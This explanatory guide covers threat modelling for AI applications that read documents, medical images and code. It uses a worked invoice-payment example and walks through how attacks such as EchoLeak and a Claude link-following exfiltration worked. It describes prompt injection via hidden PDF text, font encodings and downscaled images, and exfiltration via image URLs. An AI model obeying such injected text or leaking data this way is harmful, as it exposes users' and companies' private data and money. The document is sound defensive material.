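# Threat modelling for deployed AI applications that process documents, medical images and code

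## What is a threat model, and what does an AI component change?

Threat modelling means examining a system to find out how it could be harmed and deciding what to do about it, ideally before anyone depends on the system. The result is a threat model, a written account of the system's assets, its possible attackers, the ways harm could occur, and the responses its makers have chosen. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) dates the company's documented methods to 1999. Those methods developed around programs whose behaviour follows from code that an engineer can read. Companies and hospitals now also run applications that contain an AI model, including services that read emailed documents, tools that analyse medical scans, and assistants that write and run code. Most of the older practice still applies to these applications, but a few of its assumptions fail.

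### The four questions

Many practitioners organise threat modelling around four questions. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and then "What can go wrong?" The third question is how the team will deal with those problems, and the fourth is "Did we do a good job?" The wording developed between 2006 and 2014, and Shostack (2024) defends it almost word by word in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

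People often turn the first question into "what are we building?". Shostack objects that this version leads teams to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change, instead of concentrating on the part they are changing now. Teams usually answer with a diagram, but any drawing that gives everyone the same understanding will do. The second question avoids the word "threat" so that people without security training can answer it and meetings aren't spent arguing over definitions.

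In answer to the third question, a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents which the company never uses again. The team may well decide to stop collecting them, so that it no longer has to protect them. The last question began as a set of mechanical checks (is there a diagram, did we find threats, did we fix them) and now also covers whether the exercise was worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, uses the wording "a good enough job" instead. Shostack, who is one of the fifteen, thinks that wording helps beginners but draws attention away from quality over the long run.

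### STRIDE, on an ordinary website

When a customer orders a transfer on a bank's website, the browser sends the order to a web server, which changes a balance in a database and writes a line to a log. The assets in this system, meaning whatever is worth protecting, include the money, the account details, the passwords and a reliable record of who ordered what. An attacker's capability is what they can read, change or send. For example, someone on the same café network as the customer may be able to read and alter traffic without having a login at the bank. A dishonest customer has a valid login but no administrator's rights.

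A data flow diagram of the website shows the outside parties (the customer), the processes (the web server), the data stores (the database and the log) and the flows between them. The team marks trust boundaries on the diagram, at the points where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. One boundary lies between the browser and the server, because the customer controls the browser and the bank controls the server. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, give the working rule that every flow crossing a boundary is suspect, while analysts generally leave components inside a boundary out of direct analysis. This rule saves a great deal of work, but it makes the rest of the analysis depend on where the team places the boundaries.

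STRIDE is a checklist for the second question. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote it for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*, and its name comes from the initials of six types of threat.

| Threat type | Meaning | On the bank's website |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under a false identity | An eavesdropper picks up an unencrypted password and logs in as the customer |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone on the network alters the amount while the order is in transit |
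| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer denies having ordered a transfer, and the log has no entry for it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people with no right to it | The server returns a statement without checking whose it is |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable or unusable | A flood of requests keeps the server from answering customers |
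| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more rights than one should have | A customer reaches an administrator's function because the server fails to check who is asking |

The type of threat suggests the type of remedy. For information disclosure, Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) prescribes access control or encryption. The team addresses every relevant threat type for each element of the diagram, a procedure practitioners call "STRIDE per element".

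Examining a system one element at a time can miss threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* says that securing each component does not prove the whole system secure, because threats often appear only when systems are joined and an assumption that one of them relied on no longer holds. Deploying an AI model tends to join systems in this way, as when a company connects the model to a mailbox, a document store and a payment system that nobody designed to work together.

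### The parts of an AI application

Suppose the application receives an invoice by email. In the first step, input conversion, ordinary software extracts the text from the PDF or reads it from a photograph by optical character recognition. The application may then retrieve stored documents, such as the supplier's contract, and add them to the invoice text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives this combined input, called the prompt, and produces text. If the model also has tools, such as a database search or a payment function, its output can cause actions, and the model with its tools is called an agent. The harness is the ordinary software around the agent that runs its tool calls, checks permissions and handles its output. An output channel carries the result to where it has an effect, such as a screen or an accounting record. Logs record what happened,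 and a human reviewer may approve or correct the result.

Outside material can enter an AI application at more than one point. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a single request through eight stages. The user submits a prompt. A client program asks which tools are available, then sends the combined prompt to the model, which may draw on document stores and memory. The model returns a plan of tool calls. The client runs them, assembles a new prompt from the results, obtains a final response and delivers it. The middle stages can repeat. Outside text may therefore reach the model through the user's message, retrieval or the result of a tool call, and a diagram with a single arrow into the AI component omits two of these routes. The paper's workflow has no stage for human review, but Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*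 includes points of human approval among the things to map. This seems right, because a reviewer who sees only the model's summary is a much weaker safeguard than one who sees the original.

The diagram should also show input conversion as a separate step, because conversion can give the model different content from what a human reviewer sees. Zhang and colleagues mention images with inconspicuous text that a person overlooks but character recognition extracts.

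The threats an analyst identifies also depend on how the diagram classifies the language model. When Nagaraja and Bahsi diagrammed a conversational health assistant, they had to decide whether its language model was a process or a data store. Treating it as a process added two STRIDE threat types to the four that apply to a data store: spoofing, in which an attacker can pose as a legitimate source of the model's input, and elevation of privilege, in which careless access settings can give the model access to data or actions it should not have.

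### What the model changes

The largest change is that an AI component may treat data as instructions. Ordinary software can have this problem too. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next, and it does not inherently distinguish the developer's text from a stranger's. If a recruiter's application asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model may follow that text as an instruction.

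David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can steer. In the worst case, an attacker could therefore do as much harm through an application with tools as they could with direct access to those tools. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable", while David C says only that a complete remedy may never come. Both reason from how the models work, and neither offers a proof. On either view, a threat model diagram drawn today cannot place a trust boundary inside a prompt. The argument does not extend to every AI component. A classifier that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia receives no instructions that an attacker could replace, so the attacker has to manipulate the pixels. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text,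 is vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that a generative model can also give different answers to the same input, so analysts have to consider a range of behaviour instead of one path through the code. Microsoft concludes from this that the usual way to rank risks, multiplying impact by likelihood, misleads in very large deployments, where a one-in-a-million event may occur thousands of times a day. That conclusion depends on scale, since a hospital that analyses 200 scans a day would wait nearly fourteen years, on average, for a one-in-a-million fault. At either scale, the calculation is unreliable when an attacker can retry, or search for the input that triggers the fault, instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

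Failures are also harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues report that conventional faults typically show explicit symptoms, whereas failures of language models are implicit and depend on context. A fluent but wrong summary is easier to miss than a crashed server. Asking the model why it gave an answer is little help because, as Shostack warns, it will produce a plausible explanation rather than an accurate account of its earlier work.

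Part of the model's behaviour comes from its training data, which nobody can review the way a colleague reviews code. A company that uses someone else's model cannot change that data. Shostack suggests that it can at most consider what it knows about the data when choosing a model. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude corrupted training data from their analysis and leave it to contracts with the supplier. That is a legitimate choice of scope, but in terms of the third question, such a contract transfers the risk without removing it and does not help a patient who receives bad advice.

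Finally, the application can do harm with no attacker present. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. They defined a vulnerability as a characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack as a malicious intruder's exploitation of the vulnerability. Under these definitions, an accident is a threat that occurs without an attack. When the invoice service pays the wrong account, a fraudster may have altered the document, or character recognition may have misread a 3 as an 8. The loss is the same, but a team needs different evidence for each cause. Tests on ordinary invoices give a fair estimate of how often recognition errors will happen, but they are little help in estimating fraud, because a fraudster picks the document and tries another when one fails.

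Authors disagree about whether to include accidents in the analysis. The US standards institute NIST (2025) excludes inaccuracy and other flaws that cause failures without an adversary from its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Nagaraja and Bahsi go further and assume that the model's outputs are trustworthy, which is an odd assumption for a system that gives patients health advice. Microsoft includes accidental misuse, in which users overestimate the system, apply its output outside the setting it was built for, or accept errors that the design makes hard to spot. Shostack likewise lists fabricated answers and over-reliance alongside prompt injection. The wider scope is better for all three kinds of application here, because failures can harm people whether or not an attacker causes them.

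Microsoft overstates the contrast with older practice when it suggests that traditional threat modelling assumed teams could mitigate every risk completely. Kohnfelder and Garg told Microsoft's own teams that in many cases it was reasonable to leave a denial-of-service threat unaddressed, provided they identified it and gave a rationale. Residual risk is therefore not new, but it is central to a product that uses a language model.

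### Five terms for attacks

Some of the attacks on AI applications have names of their own.

- Prompt injection is text or image content that a model follows as an instruction although the application meant it as data. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, as with the hidden sentence in the CV.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong output: a few changed pixels, invisible to a radiologist, turn "malignant" into "benign".
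- Data poisoning is the corruption of data that a model trains on or retrieves from, so as to change its later behaviour. A supplier might slip a false price list into the store that a purchasing assistant consults.
- Exfiltration is moving confidential data out of a system to someone with no right to it, as when an assistant with access to a mailbox forwards a contract to a competitor.
- Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, learning that a man's record was among them reveals his diagnosis.

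Each requires a different capability, so a threat model has to state what its attackers can do. In NIST's scheme, indirect prompt injection requires control of an outside resource that the model consumes, and an adversarial example requires control of the input itself. Poisoning a model in training requires control of part of the training data. Membership inference may need only query access, the ability to send the model inputs and see its outputs. NIST also separates attackers by knowledge, from white-box attackers, who know the model fully, to black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its internals. Exfiltration, unlike the other four, is a result, which an attacker may achieve through prompt injection or with an ordinary stolen password.

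### Three systems

Anyone who knows the address can send input to a service that reads emailed documents, without needing an account. Such a service may extract figures from invoices, rank job applications or check expense claims, and more advanced ones look up records, send replies or start payments. Shostack imagines an expense claim that includes a sentimental story about a grandmother who always approved her employees' out-of-policy spending. He expects the claim to be approved if no other control is in place. The employer would lose money in that case, but when the service misreads an honest CV, the applicant bears the loss and will probably never learn of it.

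In a hospital, the scanner writes each image to a file in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images, and sends it to the PACS, the system that stores images and distributes them to viewers and analysis software. Some images also come from other institutions. The analysis tool takes its input from the PACS, so anyone who can alter a file before it reaches the tool can alter what the model receives. The tool may mark a suspected tumour, move a case up or down the list of scans awaiting a reading, or draft part of the report. It seldom acts on a patient directly. Most of its influence is through a radiologist, who may overrule it or come to rely on it. Errors can harm the patient through a missed disease or treatment for a disease they don't have.

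A coding assistant is an agent. The developer supplies the request, but most of what the model reads comes from repository files, bug reports and the documentation of other people's packages. Many of the people who wrote this material are strangers to the developer. The assistant edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine or in a CI pipeline, which runs automated jobs that build, test or review code when a repository changes. It often has access to secret keys. With an administrator's rights it can do anything to the machine, Shostack observes, and with a set of login credentials it can do whatever those credentials allow. A mistake may waste an afternoon of the developer's work. If the faulty code ships, it also affects the people who install the software, who may not know that an assistant wrote any of it.

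## How is a threat model for an AI application built?

The four questions don't specify a method. For an application that contains an AI model, a workable order is to set the scope, draw the diagram, mark every input that an outsider can write, trace each of those inputs to the data and actions it can reach, list the threats, rank them, and choose a response to each. In an invented example, a wholesaler receives about 2,000 invoices a month as PDF attachments to a single email address. Its accounts-payable service reads each invoice, looks up the supplier and proposes a payment, which a clerk approves or rejects.

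### Scope and forbidden actions

The team first writes down what it is analysing and what it leaves to others. Here the scope runs from the arrival of the email until an approved payment enters the queue for the bank. It excludes the bank's systems and the training of the model, which the wholesaler rents from a provider. The team should record who is responsible for each excluded part, so that later readers can tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

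Microsoft advises teams to start with assets rather than attacks, and to ask at the same time which actions the system should never take. In this service, the assets are the money, the suppliers' bank details, the prices each supplier charges, and a reliable record of who approved what. The team decides that the service must never release a payment without a person's approval, change a supplier's bank details, or send one supplier's data to anyone else.

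A prohibition stated only in the model's prompt is unreliable, because the prompt also contains the invoice, and the model may follow text in the invoice instead. The wholesaler can enforce the rule on bank details, whatever the model produces, by giving the service a database login that can read those details but not change them.

### Drawing the diagram

The diagram should show prompts, stored documents, the model, its tools and the logs as separate elements, because outsiders' text reaches each by a different route. The team also records whose text each element can contain.

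| Element | Type | Whose text it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of the email | Outside party | Anyone's |
| PDF conversion | Process | Anyone's |
| Supplier register | Data store | Clerks', and suppliers' through a notes field |
| Purchase orders | Data store | The wholesaler's buyers' |
| Prompt assembly | Process | Anyone's |
| Model, at the provider | Process | Anyone's |
| Harness, with tools for supplier lookup, payment proposals and email replies | Process | Anyone's, through the model's output |
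| Approval screen | Process | Anyone's, through the model's output |
| Payment queue | Data store | Anyone's, unless the harness restricts the fields |
| Log | Data store | Anyone's, in copies of invoices and prompts |

The diagram of the health assistant that Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed has five outside parties, seven processes and four data stores, with thirty-three flows between them. This is small enough to check by hand.

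Prompt assembly has its own row because it combines the developer's instructions, the invoice and the supplier's record into one text. Microsoft calls it a "first-class security boundary" and warns that assumptions about trust build up there unnoticed. The log needs a row because it holds copies of confidential records and of whatever strangers have sent. If someone later asks a model to summarise the log, that model could also treat the strangers' text as instructions.

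The team then draws four trust boundaries. The first lies between the sender and the mail system. The second lies between the wholesaler and the model's provider, since every prompt sends supplier data to the provider. The third lies between the model and the harness. Once the model has read an invoice, the harness has to treat the model's output as something the sender might have written. The fourth lies between the approval screen and the payment queue, and only a clerk's login may cross it.

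### Following outside text

Clerks paste parts of suppliers' emails into the notes field of the supplier register, and the lookup tool returns the whole record to the model. A supplier can therefore place text in the prompt without sending it in an invoice, and the text stays in the register for later invoices. This risk is easy to overlook because only employees can edit the register, so a quick analysis would class it as trusted. For any data store, it is useful to ask who wrote the contents, since they may not be the people with a login.

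The team follows the arrows forward from each marked input and writes down what data the model could fetch along the way and what action could come at the end. An emailed PDF passes through conversion and prompt assembly to the model, which can look up any supplier, propose a payment and write a reply. A stranger could use this path to reach the wholesaler's money and price lists.

Tool results need the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a mailbox and retrieves an email with an instruction to delete a project folder. They suggest checking a tool's output against its expected format, because a sentence in a field that should hold a number or a yes-or-no value is a warning sign. They also recommend logging the source and a fingerprint of each retrieved document, so that investigators can later establish which text the model received. The format check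 works well for account numbers and amounts but does little for fields that legitimately contain prose, such as a description of goods.

### A test for data theft

For one kind of harm there is a shortcut. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the system has access to private data;
- it is exposed to untrusted content;
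- it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

A language model may follow instructions in anything it reads, so an attacker who gets text into the system can make the model fetch private data and send it out. This attack requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an external channel, so removing any one of them prevents it. A threat modeller can check for these three conditions without estimating how well the model resists prompt injection. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

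The invoice service meets all three conditions because it can read the supplier register, takes in strangers' PDFs, and can send email. Data may also leak through the approval screen. If the screen displays images linked in the model's text, the clerk's browser will request each image from the server named in the image's address, and that address can contain stolen data. Willison also counts links that a person might click among the ways data can leak.

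Such channels can be hard to spot. Willison's weblog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack on the chat version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic had blocked the model's browsing tool from visiting addresses the model composed itself, but the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and induced the model to spell out the user's name by its choice of links. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links. A threat model therefore needs to cover any choice an outsider can observe, because that choice may carry data even when the model cannot write a message.

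Willison finds that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest condition to remove without making the system much less useful. The wholesaler removes it by replacing free-form replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness sends only to the address in the supplier register. The approval screen shows plain text, without images or links.

The test covers data theft, but an attacker targeting a payment service is more likely to want money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's conditions and widens the third to cover changing a system's state as well as communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent may meet at most two of the three conditions in a session unless a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them. The invoice service reads untrusted documents, has access to sensitive records and creates payment proposals, so its actions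 need such approval or validation even after the team has closed the email channel.

The rule's weakness is that it lets an agent with no access to sensitive systems read untrusted text and make changes. A service that could write to the payment queue might do a lot of damage even if it could not read the supplier register. The team can avoid this by counting the queue as a sensitive system, which Meta's wording allows.

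Meta also warns that a user may confirm a request blindly. Willison reports figures that Anthropic published from a study of 1,053 paid testers using a coding assistant. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative at the time, and a clerk who knows the suppliers may be more alert than a paid tester. Even so, the wholesaler would be unwise to rely on the clerk alone against serious threats.

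### What the catalogues are for

Tracing inputs shows where harm could enter, but the team may still overlook a type of harm it has never encountered. Published catalogues help with this, but they differ in what they list and how much work they take to use.

| Catalogue | Edition | What it contains | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | Ten ranked risks, with mitigations | Checking a finished list for gaps |
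| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Ten risks of models that act through tools | The same, for agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | 5.4.0 (February 2026), with an expansion announced in May | Attackers' tactics and techniques, with case studies | Working out the steps of an attack |
| NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy | 2025 | Attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Stating assumptions about attackers |
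| PHANTOM-B | 1.0 (July 2026) | Eight prompts for discussion | A first session on a language model component |
| MAESTRO | 2025 | Seven layers of an agent system | Systems with several interacting agents |

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks. According to SC Media, the first three risks on its 2026 list for language model applications are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency. The next four are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, and misinformation. The last three are hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the search technology behind retrieval-augmented generation, and failure to check the model's output before other software uses it. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its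 task requires. Hidden context exposure concerns system prompts and other material that users are not supposed to see. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this material, so it should contain no passwords and should not be the only thing enforcing a rule. An approval limit set only in the invoice service's prompt would go against this advice, because nothing else would enforce it.

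The numbering changes between editions. Excessive agency was eighth in the edition that Nagaraja and Bahsi used, was sixth in 2025 and is now third. A threat model that refers to "LLM06" without a year is therefore ambiguous, so giving the name and the edition is safer.

OWASP's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers harms that arise when a model acts and links most of its entries to incidents. It places EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions made Microsoft's Copilot leak data, under "agent goal hijack". Other entries cover the misuse of legitimate tools, corrupted memory, and polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. The entry on forged messages between agents does not apply to the invoice service, which has only one agent.

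MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional attacks. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies in version 5.1.0, of November 2025, and mentions a further update, 5.4.0, in February 2026. Cunningham (2026) announced more techniques, mitigations and case studies in May. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), each technique has carried a grade for the evidence behind it since version 5.0.0. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades help a team avoid mistaking a technique shown only in research for one that attackers commonly use, but they do not show how likely an attack on a particular company is.

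This much detail also lets analysts compare attacks. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers depend on. A defence against one of these techniques can stop several attacks.

Nagaraja and Bahsi matched an earlier OWASP list against ATLAS and found counterparts for seven of the ten entries. The other three were insecure output handling, excessive agency and overreliance. All three are weaknesses in how people design or use an application, while ATLAS mainly records what attackers do. Someone working from ATLAS alone might study every step of an attack on the invoice service without asking why the service could send free-form email. MITRE has since added techniques for attacking agents, so the gap may now be narrower.

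The NIST taxonomy is most useful when the AI component is a classifier, as in much clinical imaging, because it covers attacks on predictive models as well as generative ones. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the environment where agents interact. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers, which is a lot of work for a service with one model and three tools.

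PHANTOM-B is much lighter. Its letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Shostack intends them as prompts for finding specific threats, so a team need not argue over which heading a threat belongs under. For example, "non-explainability" might lead the wholesaler to ask what it would tell a supplier whose invoices the service keeps rejecting. PHANTOM-B deliberately includes no defences, and it does not cover threats to those who train models. Shostack rates it low on effort to learn, effort to use and detail, and rates ATLAS high on all three. He gives MAESTRO a "very high" learning effort because it does not follow the four questions, and he did not evaluate the threats it contains. These ratings come from one expert judging his own method and its rivals, and he offers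 no trial to support them.

For the invoice service, the team could sensibly apply STRIDE to every element and PHANTOM-B to the model, then use the two OWASP lists as a check. The team can use ATLAS for the few highest-ranked threats.

### Ranking the threats

A conventional ranking multiplies the loss from each threat by its probability. Suppose that a payment diverted to a fraudster would cost the wholesaler £80,000, and that tests find a misread amount in 4 of every 1,000 invoices, each costing £300 to correct. At 24,000 invoices a year, misreading costs £28,800. One analyst guesses that the probability of fraud is 5% a year, which gives an expected loss of £4,000, while a colleague guesses 50%, which gives £40,000. Fraud ranks above misreading only if its probability exceeds 36%, so the two guesses produce opposite rankings. Nobody at the wholesaler has any basis for judging whether the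 true probability is above or below 36%.

Public incident data would not give the probability of a prompt injection attack on one wholesaler. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten if risks were ranked by raw incident counts. OWASP keeps it first because practitioners rank it there, and argues that teams fight it so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that victims fail to recognise these attacks, or that criminals still have easier methods.

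The team has better evidence for judging severity and attacker access. The diagram shows that anyone with an email address can submit an invoice, while changing an account number in the register requires an employee's login. Severity depends on what the wholesaler could recover: a threat is severe if money or confidential data reaches someone who won't give it back, moderate if the wholesaler overpays a supplier it can pursue, and minor if the result is delay and extra work. The team sorts threats by severity, then lists those that need the least access first within each level. Two people may still disagree about a rank, but they can look up the answer or argue from facts.

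To deal with the problem of scale, Microsoft similarly recommends using impact to set the priority and likelihood to shape the response, so a person may handle rare but severe failures while automated controls handle frequent ones. The wholesaler can apply this to accidents, because it can measure how often they happen. For fraud, attacker access is a better guide than an invented percentage. However, ranking by access does not show how much to spend on a response, and it ignores motive, so a threat that anyone could carry out may rank high even though hardly anyone would bother.

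Teams sometimes borrow a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 and is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The base score combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges and user help it requires, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. It therefore includes both severity and access, and is a good way to compare known flaws in bought-in components such as the PDF converter.

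The base score measures the severity of a flaw, though, not the risk to a particular company. It is the same whether the invoice service handles payments of £50 or £5 million. Version 4.0, published in 2023, lets a company adjust the score to its own circumstances, but only in coarse steps, such as rating the importance of integrity as low, medium or high. CVSS cannot precisely record that an injection works once in twenty attempts. It also doesn't cover conversion errors, such as a misread digit on a genuine invoice, because no attacker is exploiting a vulnerability.

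### Responses, owners and tests

The table ranks the resulting threats. The severity ratings describe the service as the team first designed it, before any of the responses.

| Threat and entry point | Attacker access needed | Consequence | Response | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an emailed PDF leads the model to propose payment to an account printed on the invoice | Any email address | Severe: a fraudster gets the money | The harness takes account numbers only from the supplier register | Send invoices with a different printed account, some with added instructions; no proposal may use that account |
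| Text in an emailed PDF leads the model to put other suppliers' prices in its reply | Any email address | Severe: confidential prices leave the company | The harness sends a fixed acknowledgement, only to registered addresses | Add a fictitious supplier to the register and search outgoing mail for its details |
| A supplier's text in the notes field steers the model on later invoices | Being a supplier whose message a clerk copies | Severe: money or data can reach an outsider repeatedly | The lookup tool leaves out the notes | Put a marker phrase in the notes; it must never appear in a logged prompt |
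| An employee changes a supplier's account number in the register | A login with write access | Severe: the employee receives that supplier's payments | A second employee phones the supplier before any change takes effect | Attempt a change with one login |
| Conversion misreads an amount on a scanned invoice | None; there is no attacker | Moderate: the wholesaler overpays and must reclaim the money | Ordinary code checks the total against the invoice lines and the purchase order | Run 1,000 past invoices with known amounts and count the errors that get through |
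| A supplier raises its price and adds text claiming that the buyer agreed | Being an existing supplier | Moderate: the wholesaler overpays a company it can pursue | Ordinary code compares the price with the order and sends differences to the buyer | Submit inflated invoices with such text; every one must reach the buyer |
| A sender floods the address with very long PDFs | Any email address | Minor: late payments and higher model charges | The mail system limits pages per file and files per sender; the harness caps daily spending | Send ten times the normal volume and time the processing of genuine invoices |

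The harness ignores any account number the model supplies, so the response to the diverted payment does not depend on the model detecting the fraud. A single proposal containing the printed account shows that this rule is broken, so the test allows none. Misreading needs a different kind of test because some errors will always get through. The team has to decide in advance how many it will accept, then measure whether the service stays within that number.

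The responses also leave gaps that the threat model should record. An electricity bill has no purchase order, so neither of the checks against orders works for it. The team might send all such invoices to a clerk without a proposed payment, which takes more time, or accept the risk for those below a fixed amount. If it accepts the risk, it should write down who decided this and why.

Every response needs a named owner who has to keep it working. The lead developer might own the rule on account numbers, and the finance manager might own the phone call before a change of bank details. Without an owner, the phone call is likely to be the first step that staff skip in a busy month, and no automated test will detect that it has stopped.

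### When to revise

A threat model describes the application on a particular date, so the team should list in advance the changes that require a review: a new tool, a new source of documents, a new model version, a change in who may approve payments, or an incident. Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Zhang and colleagues list "model drift" as one of fourteen threat categories and attribute it to causes such as gradual shifts in the inputs and updates to the retrieval index. If the wholesaler takes on suppliers who send photographs of handwritten invoices, conversion errors may rise even though nobody has changed the code. The team should therefore run the misreading test on recent invoices every month and review the threat model if the error rate exceeds the agreed limit.

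New tools deserve the most suspicion. For example, a developer might later let the service search the web to confirm suppliers' tax numbers. This may well catch some fraud, but the model now writes search queries that leave the company, and those queries can contain a price list. The service again meets all three of Willison's conditions, so the team has to trace the inputs again before it releases the new tool.

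## How can a document manipulate the application that reads it?

A document passes through several programs before a language model reads it, and the model's answer passes through more before it has any effect. At each step, what the software handles can differ from what a person sees. Suppose a cleaning company emails a 20-page tender to a town council as a PDF. The council's application stores all tenders, answers officials' questions about them and can message bidders.

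### From arrival to action

A parser first extracts the text from the file. A PDF records which characters to draw and where, and many parsers collect the characters without checking whether a reader could see them. White text on a white page, or text in a microscopic font, therefore reaches the model like any other text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of manipulated peer review, also lists font encodings and external resources as ways to hide content. A font encoding links each drawn shape to a character, so a malicious file can display one word to a human reader while the parser extracts another. The file's metadata, such as its title and keywords, may also end up in the model's input, although few readers would look at it.

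Different parsers can also extract different text from the same file. A PDF may contain form fields, comments and hidden layers, and parsers differ in which of these they read. If the council's security scanner and its AI application use different parsers, the scanner may check one text while the model receives another.

A scanned tender has no text to extract, so the application runs character recognition or gives the image to a vision-language model. Software commonly shrinks large images to a size the model accepts. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can prepare an image in which words become legible only at the smaller size. An official who checks the original at full size won't see them.

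The application then splits the text into chunks and indexes each one separately. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of 128 tokens, which is less than a page. The index may hold word counts for each chunk, an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) or both. Splitting can mislead the model even when everyone is honest. If the tender gives a price on one page and a condition on that price on the next, the model may receive the price without the condition.

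When an official asks a question, the retriever compares it with every chunk and selects the most similar ones, perhaps only three. It does not check whether a chunk is true or who wrote it, so a bidder's description of the council's procurement rules may rank above the rules themselves.

The selected chunks then go into the prompt. By then they have lost the letterhead, colour and page position that would have shown a human reader where they came from.

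The model's answer is also text, and the chat window turns parts of it into formatting, links and images. The browser uses a complete web address for each link or image, but the official sees only a few underlined words or a picture. If the model calls the messaging tool, the harness receives a recipient and the full text, but the official may see only a notice that a message was sent.

### EchoLeak

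Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported a way to make it send private data to an outsider who had only emailed an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the team's account. The attacker had no login and could not question Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) sets out a threat model in which the attack needed only an employee who sometimes used Copilot for normal work. The data crossed four trust boundaries on its way out, and Microsoft had controls at most of them.

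The first boundary separated the company's mail from the outside world. Microsoft ran a classifier to keep prompt injections from reaching the model, but it let the email through because the text read like ordinary instructions to a colleague and never mentioned AI. Ravia points out that training such a classifier takes many examples, because an injection can be on any subject and in any tone or language, but good collections of real injections are scarce.

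The email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it, which moved it across a second boundary, from the mailbox into the prompt. A short email on one subject would have come up only for questions on that subject, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that covered many common office topics. It expected Copilot to split the email into chunks that would each match different questions. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but in its tests Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics.

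The email's text was then in the same prompt as the employee's private files, and it instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information available. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, since it results from language models' long-standing inability to distinguish text from different sources.

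The third boundary lay between the model's output and the employee's screen. Copilot could not send email, so the model placed the stolen data inside a web address in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed external links written in the usual notation but missed an alternative one. The employee would still have had to click a link, but an image needed no click because the browser requests images automatically.

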